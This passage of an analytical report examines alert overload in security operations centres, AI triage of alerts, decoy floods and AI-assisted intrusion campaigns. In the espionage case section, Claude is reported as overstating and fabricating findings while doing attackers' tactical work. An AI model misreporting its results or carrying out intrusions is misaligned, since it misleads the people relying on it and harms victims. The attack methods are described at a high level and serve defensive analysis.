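The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. The researchers surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 staff at seven SOCs, most of them in the security business. In the survey, 12 of the 20 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Estimates of the share of alerts that were valid varied a lot. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

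Most of what analysts called false positives were "benign triggers", in which the rule works as intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java on a machine whose owner has decided to keep that version. Other false positives are plain mistakes. One analyst's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database. The SOC could not turn the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

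Yang and colleagues examined 14.4 million alerts from the supercomputing centre, dated between December 2020 and July 2022. They linked 1,114 of them, or about 0.01%, to successful attacks. Failed attempts accounted for 27% and benign triggers for at least 49%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

Software handled 45% of these alerts automatically, mostly by blocking the address that caused them. That left nearly 14,000 a day. Even if all nine members of the team had worked every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. That is too short to examine an alert properly by any reasonable standard, so the centre was far over capacity.

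The overload seems to have caused surprisingly few misses. Eleven attacks succeeded in the years for which the researchers had alert data, and the monitoring tool led the team to seven of them. One of the seven, an insider using the centre's computers to mine Bitcoin, set off a single relevant alert on a day with nearly 25,000. The sensors raised no relevant alert for the other four attacks, so more analysts would not have caught them. The team learned of those four from users or other outside sources.

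This evidence covers only the attacks that somebody eventually found, so the unexplained 24% could include a break-in that nobody has noticed. It also comes from a single SOC with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues expect that SOC to differ from those at large companies and government agencies.

Overload may do more harm by delaying analysts than by leaving alerts unopened. At the supercomputing centre, most attacks began outside working hours, but the team made most of its discoveries during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The database attacker had more than three hours before anyone intervened. In Prophet's survey, the average alert waits 55 minutes (the median is 23) before an analyst picks it up, and the investigation then takes another 75. Kohgadai cites a CrowdStrike figure of 29 minutes for the average breakout time, the time criminals take to move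 from the first machine they compromise to others. By that measure, many SOCs open alerts after attackers have had time to reach other machines.

### More attacks or more sensors

In Vectra AI's surveys, the average number of daily alerts fell by a third, from 4,484 in 2023 to 2,992 in 2026. But in a 2025 survey by Cybersecurity Insiders, which Vectra AI's guide also cites, 77% of organisations said their alerts had increased. These findings conflict, so we can't safely assume that alerts are increasing everywhere, let alone that AI is the cause.

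Alerts at the supercomputing centre fell even faster, from about 135,000 a day in 2018–2020 to 25,000 a day in 2020–2022, partly because a new variant of the Mirai botnet had scanned the network heavily in 2018 and partly because the centre had improved its rules. In early 2022, alerts jumped because of a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Many of the scans for the flaw came from outside firms that the centre had brought in to test its security, and those tests produced roughly 2.5 million alerts. Failures in the logging system produced another 2.5 million.

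The total can also depend on what counts as one alert. Zeek combines many scans by the same attacker into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues counted each target separately, the total for the same attacks rose from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million.

More tools usually mean more alerts. In a 2022 cloud security survey reported by Security Magazine, organisations with ten or more tools were 67% more likely to get over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. The tools may not cause the whole difference, since larger organisations probably have both more tools and more to monitor. Poorly written rules also produce unnecessary alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to design detection rules, cites research in which overly general rules create a lot of needless work. It also repeats a criticism of machine-learning triage as an "end of pipe" solution, since triage deals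 with the excess alerts after bad rules have produced them.

If AI doubled the number of failed attacks on the supercomputing centre, the total number of alerts would rise by 27%. But the researchers identified failed attacks as those that software had automatically blocked, so almost none of the new ones would reach an analyst if they were equally easy to recognise. Doubling the successful attacks would add 0.01% to the total. In this SOC, a careless change to a detection rule could overload the analysts more than a large rise in routine attacks. The result would be different if AI helped attackers vary their methods enough to avoid the automatic block.

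In Prophet's survey, 56% of respondents said they had experienced more AI-driven attacks over the past year. Respondents would often have had to guess whether AI was behind an attack, and the figure doesn't show how many alerts those attacks produced.

### Why people miss rare attacks

Analysts who have time to open an alert may still miss an attack because attacks are so rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the trials and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

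Even rarer targets can be much harder to spot. In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal items, players caught only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and attempts to reduce the effect have often failed, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

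Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in security. They had people do a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes the remaining ones harder to notice. At 1%, however, each person faced only three attacks, so one lapse of attention greatly affected that person's score.

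*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) used a task closer to SOC work. Its 51 participants, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, each judged 50 alerts about logins from two distant cities. They had to decide whether someone could have travelled between the cities in time, or whether there was an innocent explanation such as a VPN, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

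| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant. With so many false alarms, participants mainly became slower and escalated more harmless alerts. At the slower pace, a person can judge about 170 alerts an hour instead of 230, a drop of roughly a quarter. More harmless alerts also reach the senior analysts, who need longer for each one. Layman and Roden suggest that people may start to miss more attacks only when real ones are very rare, as in Sawyer and Hancock's 1% condition.

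These experiments partly support the saturation claim. False alerts reduce analysts' capacity, as Axelsson suspected. But extra attacks make attacks less rare, which should make people slightly better at noticing them. Where only one alert in 10,000 is real, doubling the attacks would hardly improve people's ability to notice them.

In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 SOC employees correctly judged 83% of the real alarms they were shown from their own workplace, but they could seldom justify their decisions properly. These results provide a useful baseline for AI.

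### Whether AI can read the rest

If software could investigate every alert as well as a person, defenders could handle a growing load by adding computers, as they do with spam. Many security operations centers (SOCs) are trying this. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

In Prophet's survey, teams that already use AI say it cuts investigation time by about a third on average, which would let them investigate about 50% more alerts in the same time. For the average organisation in the Ponemon survey, that would raise the share of alerts it investigates from 37% to about 56%, still leaving nearly half uninvestigated.

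Letting AI decide which alerts a person needs to see would save much more time, provided it rarely discards a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recorded activity from a simulated four-day attack on a company network. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, received 1,247 alerts one at a time, including 225 from the attack. It could search the surrounding records before dismissing or escalating each one.

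The model missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts across five common ways of organising its work. It often treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that the activity was harmless. In one of the five designs, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking the model to review its own answer made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

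Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work between several copies of the model. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence, and a third decides. To dismiss an alert, the third copy must have stronger grounds than a search that found nothing. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, and each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents to process.

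It also escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. Applied to the 4,330 daily alerts in the Ponemon survey, that rate would give the seven staff about 50 false alarms a day. At 75 minutes each, those would take the whole team slightly more than one working day. The AI would cost around $470 a day. An organisation that now neglects most of its alerts could then thoroughly investigate nearly every suspicious one.

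The result may not hold as well in a real company. Three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the test, whereas a real network has many more kinds of harmless but unusual activity. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two types of noisy website scanning, and the system caught 217 of them. It missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains greater control of a machine. Five alerts are too few to establish a miss rate, but attackers who have already got inside are the ones a SOC most needs to find. However, GPT-4.1 is far behind the best current models, and the researchers got almost the same results from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B.

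*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested a different AI agent, which had a similar detection rate but would save analysts much less work. The agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. At that rate, analysts at the average organisation in the Ponemon survey would still have to check more than 1,100 false alarms a day. *SIR-Bench* notes that experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% of real attacks, but that range comes from general operational data, and the analysts did not judge the same cases.

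Overall accuracy can hide both missed attacks and false alarms. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly (97.1%) in one set, but it missed one of the only five real attacks. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. On a larger and more balanced set, GPT-5 found 96% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

Most SOCs do not yet trust AI enough to use it this way. In Prophet's survey, only 30% of the teams using AI said that its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and 57% required a person to review every verdict before closing an alert. Those teams can close only as many alerts as their people can review. Reviewers also have another rare target to look for, the AI's mistakes, which become rarer as the AI improves.

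## Messages sent in bulk to hide an attack

Most of the noise in a SOC comes from harmless activity and badly written rules, but attackers can also create it on purpose. They have flooded inboxes, phones and bank websites to get something past the people responsible for them. In the best-documented cases, though, the flood seldom hid the real attack. More often, it gave the attacker an excuse to call the target or another chance to succeed.

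### Subscription emails and a fake help desk

In email bombing, an attacker signs a victim's address up for many newsletters and other subscriptions, whose messages then fill the inbox. The messages come from legitimate services, so a filter that checks them one at a time is unlikely to block them. Gandhi (2025), in *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, compares the result to a denial-of-service attack on the victim's attention.

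A flood of messages can hide one that the victim needs to see, such as a security warning. BACS, the Swiss cyber security agency, distinguishes this tactic from a case it handled in 2024, in which the attackers wanted the victim to notice the flood and accept help from a fake help desk.

Microsoft (2024) had described the same trick that May. A criminal group flooded employees' inboxes, then phoned them, posing as IT support and offering to fix the spam. Employees who accepted gave the caller control of their computers, and in several cases the group then spread Black Basta ransomware through the network.

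The flood of messages can be small. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* describes an attack in early 2025 in which the main target received 24 unwanted emails in three minutes. As the emails arrived, an attacker phoned from what looked like the IT department's number, and the employee granted remote access. The attackers stayed in the network for nine days and copied 868 GB of data, although security software largely confined their ransomware to the one unprotected server.

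The 24 emails made the call believable, but they were too few to exhaust anyone's attention, since a person could delete them in a minute. Sophos' *Inside 3AM ransomware tactics and how to defend against real world attacks* describes another case, in which the victim got more than 3,000 emails in 45 minutes before a similar call. The number of emails may therefore matter less than the timing of the call.

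These employees did not notice that the caller was an impostor. In *Are Former Black Basta Affiliates Automating Executive Targeting?*, Dilgen and Feminella recommend that companies verify every request for remote access through a separate channel, for example by calling the employee back on a registered number. They do not measure how often this stops an attack, but a call to the real IT department would have exposed the faked number in the Sophos case.

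Filters can also count messages instead of judging each one. Microsoft's new filter tracks how much mail a person receives from different sources over time and moves a suspected flood to the junk folder. In mid-2025 it was blocking 20,000 to 30,000 messages a day across 200 to 300 users, or roughly 100 per user. But in comments under Gandhi's announcement, one customer reported two attacks that got through, and an alert that arrived eight hours after a flood and a fake call. Dilgen and Feminella found that attackers sometimes ran malicious code within 12 minutes of the first chat message, so an alert that late helps mainly with the clean-up.

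### Uber's login prompts

Many companies protect accounts with a second check, a prompt on the user's phone to approve the login. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this prompt repeatedly. Uber's *Security update* (2022) reports that an attacker did this to a contractor, who eventually approved a login. InfoQ (2022) adds that the attacker posed as Uber's IT staff.

The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and downloaded internal messages, along with information from an invoicing tool. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories.

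Each prompt was itself an attempt to break in, so the prompts wore down one person's patience but did not hide a separate attack. If a user has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting any given prompt, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 prompts is 63% even without saturation, as in the breach formula in *Defense in Depth*. If the user becomes careless as the prompts continue, which seems likely, the chance is higher.

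A rate limit reduces the number of tries. With a maximum of five prompts, the chance in this example falls to about 5%. With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user has to type into the phone. People who are not logging in don't see the number, so they cannot approve the attacker's login with a careless tap. But a fake IT worker could read them the number over the phone, so number matching should work better against fatigue than against deception. Uber said only that it was strengthening its login policies, so we can't tell from its case which measure would have worked.

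### A flood of traffic during a bank theft

On 24 December 2012, thieves began stealing money from the accounts of Ascent Builders, a construction firm in Sacramento. Soon afterwards, a flood of junk traffic knocked its bank's website offline. The thieves took more than $900,000 and sent it through 62 people they had recruited to pass it on, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2013).

The flood could have occupied the bank's technical staff and kept customers from checking their accounts. Ascent's controller had already failed to reach the bank's site that morning because malware on the controller's computer displayed a false message that the site was down for 24 hours. The firm learned of the theft two days later, when KrebsOnSecurity contacted it after interviewing one of the recruits. The thieves made more transfers that day. At the time of the report, the bank had recovered about half the money.

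KrebsOnSecurity's headline says that the flood hid the theft, but the first batch of transfers went through before the flood started. The bank did not comment, so nobody outside it knows what its staff would otherwise have caught. The flood may have done more to delay the response than to hide the theft, which would have given the recruits time to send the money abroad.

Three days before the theft, the regulator of US national banks had warned about this tactic in an alert (OCC, 2012). The alert says that fraudsters used traffic floods to distract bank staff, and that floods had also stopped customers from reporting fraud and banks from warning customers. It advises banks to have enough staff for the whole attack, hire outside firms in advance to help manage the traffic, and prepare other ways to reach customers. With this added capacity, a flood need not pull people away from checking payments.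 *DDoS Attacks Pulling Attention Away from Bank Cyberheists*, from Tom's Guide, reports that other warnings from that period mention attempted transfers of up to $2.1 million during similar distractions.

### Decoys that compete for an operator's attention

Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, engineers at New York University, modelled the purest form of the tactic, which they call an informational denial-of-service attack. The attacker hides real attacks among decoys that set off alerts. Each decoy uses up some of an operator's attention, much as an extra missile uses up an interceptor in the salvo model.

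Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, assume that an alert does not reveal whether it comes from a decoy or a real attack. The operator can inspect only one alert at a time and needs enough time without distraction to judge it correctly. In the simplest version, the operator drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate *a*, and each takes a time *d* to judge, the chance of finishing one before the next arrives is

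e^(−*ad*).

If alerts arrive every 10 seconds on average and each takes 20 seconds to judge, *ad* (the average number of new alerts that arrive in the time it takes to judge one) is 2, and the operator finishes only 14% of them.

Huang and Zhu's remedy is to make some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing their sound or showing them in a pale colour. If the software highlights only one alert in every *m*, the operator can keep working until the next highlighted one arrives. The chance of finishing rises to

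e^(−*ad*) × [1 + *ad* + (*ad*)²/2! + … + (*ad*)^(*m*−1)/(*m*−1)!].

In the same example, this gives:

| Alerts highlighted | Chance of finishing a highlighted alert | Alerts finished per 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 14 |
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 20 |
| 1 in 3 | 68% | 23 |
| 1 in 4 | 86% | 21 |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | 19 |

The operator gets through the most alerts when the software plays down two out of three. If it plays down more, the extra time for each remaining alert no longer makes up for the ones the operator never sees. Huang and Zhu likewise found that moderate deliberate inattention gave the lowest risk, unless the penalty for an unjudged alert was far greater than the reward for a correct judgement. In that case, it was better to highlight every alert and inspect each one hastily.

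The benefit depends heavily on how distractible the operator is. Someone who ignored every interruption would finish one alert every 20 seconds, or 50 per 100 arrivals. That is more than twice the best result in the table, so a team might gain as much by muting notifications.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) presents a more detailed version, in which operators can finish some alerts despite interruptions but work less efficiently when too many arrive at once. Alerts are labelled as high or low criticality, which is a useful but imperfect clue to whether an attack is real. Software learns by trial and error how many of the next alerts to play down, up to three.

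Huang and Zhu tested this in a simulated industrial plant, where attacks arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average. Playing down three alerts worked best for every type, and cut the expected cost by 16% to 20%. The costs were estimates, such as $300 for each alert the operator did not finish, and no human operators took part.

In one test, playing down alerts no longer helped once decoys made up over 80% of attacks. The attacker could spend $270 a day, and a real attack cost four cents and a decoy a tenth as much. The more decoys the attacker used, the greater the risk, probably because the operator ran out of time to inspect alerts. At 80% decoys, the attacker can afford about 24,000 attacks a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. Even with three in four alerts played down, the operator has only about 14 seconds for each inspection, and recognising a real attack takes 15 to 20.

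When a decoy cost half as much as a real attack, the attacker did best by sending roughly equal numbers of each. Sending both faster also raised the risk, but the attacker's costs rose steeply. Huang and Zhu call this tradeoff the "attacker's dilemma".

### How often attackers flood on purpose

Gandhi's figure of 200 to 300 users a day is very small for a service as large as Microsoft's, though it includes only the floods that the filter recognised. Sophos documented more than 15 incidents of email bombing followed by a fake help-desk call between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and later found over 55 attempts.

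*Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams* (Markovic, 2026) described the scheme as recurring in October 2026, and Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* covered further attacks in November. Dilgen and Feminella report that 77% of the incidents they saw in March 2026 targeted executives, managers and directors, up from 59% in the previous two months.

The rapid growth in fake help-desk calls does not show that email floods have also increased. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), weekly attempts at malicious calls over Teams, its workplace chat program, reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June. But Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* explains that the callers typically warned of an account lockout, a story that doesn't require an email flood.

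### What AI could add

None of these accounts describes decoys written by AI. Dilgen and Feminella think the attackers automated some of their work, partly because the attackers once opened chats with different employees 29 seconds apart, but an ordinary script could do that.

The messages in a subscription flood vary because they come from many different senders, but few are relevant to the recipient's work. A finance manager can tell at a glance that a shop's newsletter is not a question about an invoice. AI could instead write hundreds of supplier queries and payment reminders that resemble the manager's usual mail, and the manager would have to read part of each one to dismiss it. A filter might still detect the volume, but moving everything to junk would remove genuine queries too. In a SOC, varied decoys would be harder for software to combine into a single alert.

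In Huang and Zhu's simple model, the operator's chance of finishing an alert depends on the product *ad*, so doubling the time each decoy takes to judge lowers that chance as much as doubling the number of alerts. In the example above, either change would cut the share of alerts finished from 14% to 2% if the software highlighted every alert. AI could increase both the number of alerts and the time each decoy takes to judge, while also making decoys cheaper, and cheap decoys defeated Huang and Zhu's strategy.

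AI might also remove the fake help desk's need for people to make the calls. According to Sophos, leaked chats show that the Black Basta group had a full script for its phone operators. A gang with ten callers gains little from flooding 1,000 inboxes, but it would gain more if software could hold the conversations.

### Why an attacker might stay quiet

A flood is also a warning sign for defenders. Microsoft has published a search that finds abnormal jumps in one person's incoming mail, and Dilgen and Feminella advise companies to warn employees as soon as a flood begins. Defenders can then block the accounts behind the flood. In *Free Tenants, Fake Help Desks*, McNeese (2026) followed one email-bombing operator who repeatedly lost web domains over eight weeks. But the operator then switched to free Microsoft 365 accounts, which have no registration record or reputation for defenders to check.

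Many attackers don't need to send decoys, because their targets already get so many alerts. If the insider who mined Bitcoin at the supercomputing centre had sent 1,000 decoys, they would have increased that day's alerts by only 4% and might have given the team a reason to investigate.

Flooding therefore suits attackers who need only a few minutes of confusion, such as someone making a fraudulent call or transfer. It is riskier for an intruder who must stay undetected for days. The attackers in the 24-email case seem to have worked this way. Once they had remote access, they ran their tools where the company's security software could not detect them.

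## Break-ins by known methods at larger scale

An intruder who has to stay quiet inside one network can still try to break into thousands of others. In 2025 and 2026, Amazon and Anthropic documented criminals and spies who used AI to do this, mostly by methods defenders already knew. The attackers got into many organisations that lacked basic protections and tended to give up on the rest. None of the accounts describes a defender who failed because too many attacks arrived at once, but a simple model suggests that such a failure could happen very suddenly.

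### Six hundred firewalls in five weeks

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, thinks the attacker was one person or a small group. A FortiGate is a firewall that sits between a company's network and the internet and often handles remote logins.

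The attacker broke into FortiGate devices without needing a flaw in them. A program searched for login pages that administrators had left exposed to the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords. This worked on devices with a weak password and no second login check. Each device held a file that described the network behind it and contained its remote users' passwords in recoverable form. The attacker decoded these files with AI-written scripts and used the passwords to move further into the networks. At several organisations, the attacker copied the entire database of login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, perhaps to prepare for ransomware.

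The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help write the tools and plan the attacks. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. AWS judges that an operation of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team.

The AI did not make up for the attacker's lack of skill when a plan went wrong. The attacker's working notes, left on a server where anyone could read them, record repeated failures against targets that had installed their updates, closed the ports the attack needed or used a different operating system. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier target after meeting defences like these.

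AWS doesn't report how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. There were fewer than 600 victims, since some organisations had several of the devices.

This campaign is good evidence that volume can cause harm, but not that it saturates defenders. The attacker spread the attempts over many defenders, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that any of them had too much to examine. Harm from such campaigns should at first grow roughly in proportion to the number of organisations the attacker reaches, then more slowly as unprotected login pages run out.

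### Extortion, espionage and a supplier with 200 customers

Anthropic can directly observe some misuse of its Claude models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal had Claude Code scan thousands of remote-login gateways, help steal passwords, sort the stolen files and work out how much to demand based on each victim's finances. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 and threatened to publish the data.

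A simulated summary of the criminal's work lists several companies as abandoned targets, without giving reasons. If the criminal found all 17 victims through the scans, fewer than one scanned gateway in 100 led to a victim. As with spam, a low success rate matters little when each attempt costs almost nothing.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies and got into "a handful" of them. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting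 a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes approving what to take. Those two reviews take at most half an hour per target, so one person could handle 16 targets in an eight-hour day.

The attackers also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes wider-reaching campaigns. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Another operator in the same collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and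 keys that developers had left in the code.

The thieves took the data from the supplier, so its 200 customers' own defences, however good, could not protect it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that breaches through suppliers and other third parties rose by 60% and now make up 48% of all breaches.

Other campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 account achieved less. A Russian-speaking criminal found one method that worked against an AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 others in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes break-ins or data theft at three of them.

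That group also ran AI agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A Russian espionage operation used agents to test its malware against security software and rebuild it until the software no longer recognised it. Both abilities are new, and the second would make even a single attack harder for a defender to catch.

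### What the counts leave out

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. They also can't show how many more organisations the attackers attacked because of AI, since nobody knows how many they would have attacked without it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

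Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. The rating also measures how worrying the AI's help was, not whether an attack succeeded. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't show how fast the total is growing.

Verizon's 2026 review of more than 31,000 security incidents, which looks beyond a single AI company, concludes that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. This agrees with the NCSC's account of the attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Verizon's conclusion is a judgement about methods and does not measure how many attacks AI has added.

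### Eight more layers for a thousand times the attacks

Most of the attackers described so far made a few attempts on each of many targets. AI could also let attackers make a huge number of attempts on one target, each different from the last. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that this would require surprisingly little extra defence.

Lohn starts from the breach formula in *Defense in Depth*. A company has *n* layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and malware scanners. Each layer fails against a given attack with probability *p*, so an attack gets through all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. If *N* attacks arrive, the chance that at least one succeeds is

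*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*.

The formula reconciles two common claims about computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists as an advantage of defence that an attacker has to get past every layer, and as an advantage of offence that an attacker needs to succeed only once. In the formula, *n* represents the first advantage and *N* the second. Because *n* is an exponent on *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds shrinks very quickly as defenders add layers.

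In Lohn's main example, each layer is poor and fails 43% of the time. The chance of at least one breach is then:

| Layers | 5 attacks | 5,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 34% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 66% |
| 18 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Ten layers keep the risk from five attacks at about 0.1%. With a thousand times as many attacks, at least one would probably get through, but eight more layers would bring the risk back to about 0.1%. Alternatively, the company could keep its ten layers and halve the failure rate of each one, which would divide each attack's chance of success by 1,024.

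Eight more layers are not free, as Lohn points out. They may slow down computers, annoy employees and cost money.

### When the layers fail together

The formula treats the attacks as independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. This has seldom been true of automated attacks. If a worm sends the same code to a company 5,000 times and the defences stop the first copy, they will normally stop the rest. The FortiGate attacker was more like the worm than like Lohn's creative attackers, because standard tools and reused passwords tend to fail in the same way each time. For attacks like these, the formula overstates how much the risk grows with the number of attacks.

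It also assumes that the layers fail independently, which can greatly understate the danger. A FortiGate's configuration file contained passwords for the network the device protected. In at least one organisation, the chief administrator's password was either weak or in that file because somebody had reused it. If one stolen password opens five of a company's ten layers, those five count as one, which leaves six independent layers. The risk from five attacks then rises from 0.1% to 3%.

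Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate, a cautious choice because unequal rates with the same average would let fewer attacks through. Two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks. If one always fails and the other never does, the average failure rate is still half, but no attacks get through.

### One alert queue behind twenty layers

Lohn's second model is closer to the work of a security team. It doesn't expect any layer to hold. Each one delays the attacker for a time *τ*, during which defenders notice the intruder at an average rate *λ*. The chance of getting past one layer unnoticed is e^(−*λτ*), and the chance of at least one breach in *N* attacks is

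*L* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*λτn*))^*N*.

If *λτ* is 1, an attacker has a 37% chance of getting past each layer. With 20 layers and 100,000 attacks, the chance of a breach is 0.02%. Doubling the attacks to 200,000 raises it to 0.04%.

This result depends on *λ* staying the same however many attacks arrive. Lohn shows that the risk is very sensitive to *λτ*, but doesn't consider whether a flood of attacks might lower *λ*, which could happen if people have to read the alerts.

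The following extension is not in Lohn's paper. In it, all 20 layers send their alerts to one team, which checks as many as it can, chosen at random. The number of attacks stays at 100,000, and any additional alerts are false. Once alerts exceed the team's capacity, the detection rate falls in proportion to the share of alerts the team can check.

| Alerts, as a multiple of capacity | *λτ* | Chance of at least one breach |
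|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 99% |

Halving the detection rate takes the company from almost certainly safe to almost certainly breached. An attacker who is harder to notice at one layer is harder to notice at all 20, and this advantage multiplies across the layers just as their protection does.

Adding layers would no longer help much either. If each new layer produces as many alerts as each old one, doubling the layers doubles the alerts and halves the chance that anyone checks a given alert. The product *λτn*, and therefore the risk, stays the same. Lohn's inexpensive remedy for a rise in attacks therefore fails for a team that already has more alerts than it can check, unless the new layers can act without the team.

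Automatic detection would help. If ten of the 20 layers detect and remove intruders without human involvement, and overload halves the detection rate only at the other ten, the risk is 3% instead of 99%. The company could also slow attackers, since doubling *τ* makes up for halving *λ*. Lohn mentions limiting file transfer speeds, locking accounts and requiring a person to approve risky actions. The first two look better for an overloaded team, because approvals would give people even more to judge.

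A short overload can be worse than a mild, permanent one. If detection is 1% weaker all the time, the risk rises only from 0.02% to 0.025%. But if detection works normally 99% of the time and stops completely for the other 1%, in periods long enough for an attack to finish, about 1,000 of the 100,000 attacks would face no detection. In this model, they would all succeed. The average detection rate is the same in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average would not notice the difference.

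Random checking is a pessimistic assumption, however. Overload seems to have caused few misses at the supercomputing centre in Illinois, for example. The table shows what could happen if triage fails, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened at a real company.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. In this version, a layer stays broken for the attacker who broke it until defenders notice and repair it, and every attempt risks detection. If each of 15 layers takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would raise this to about 9%. If overload instead cut the chance of detection to 2.5%, the same formula implies that about 70 of the 100,000 would succeed.

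### Which defences get better as both sides grow

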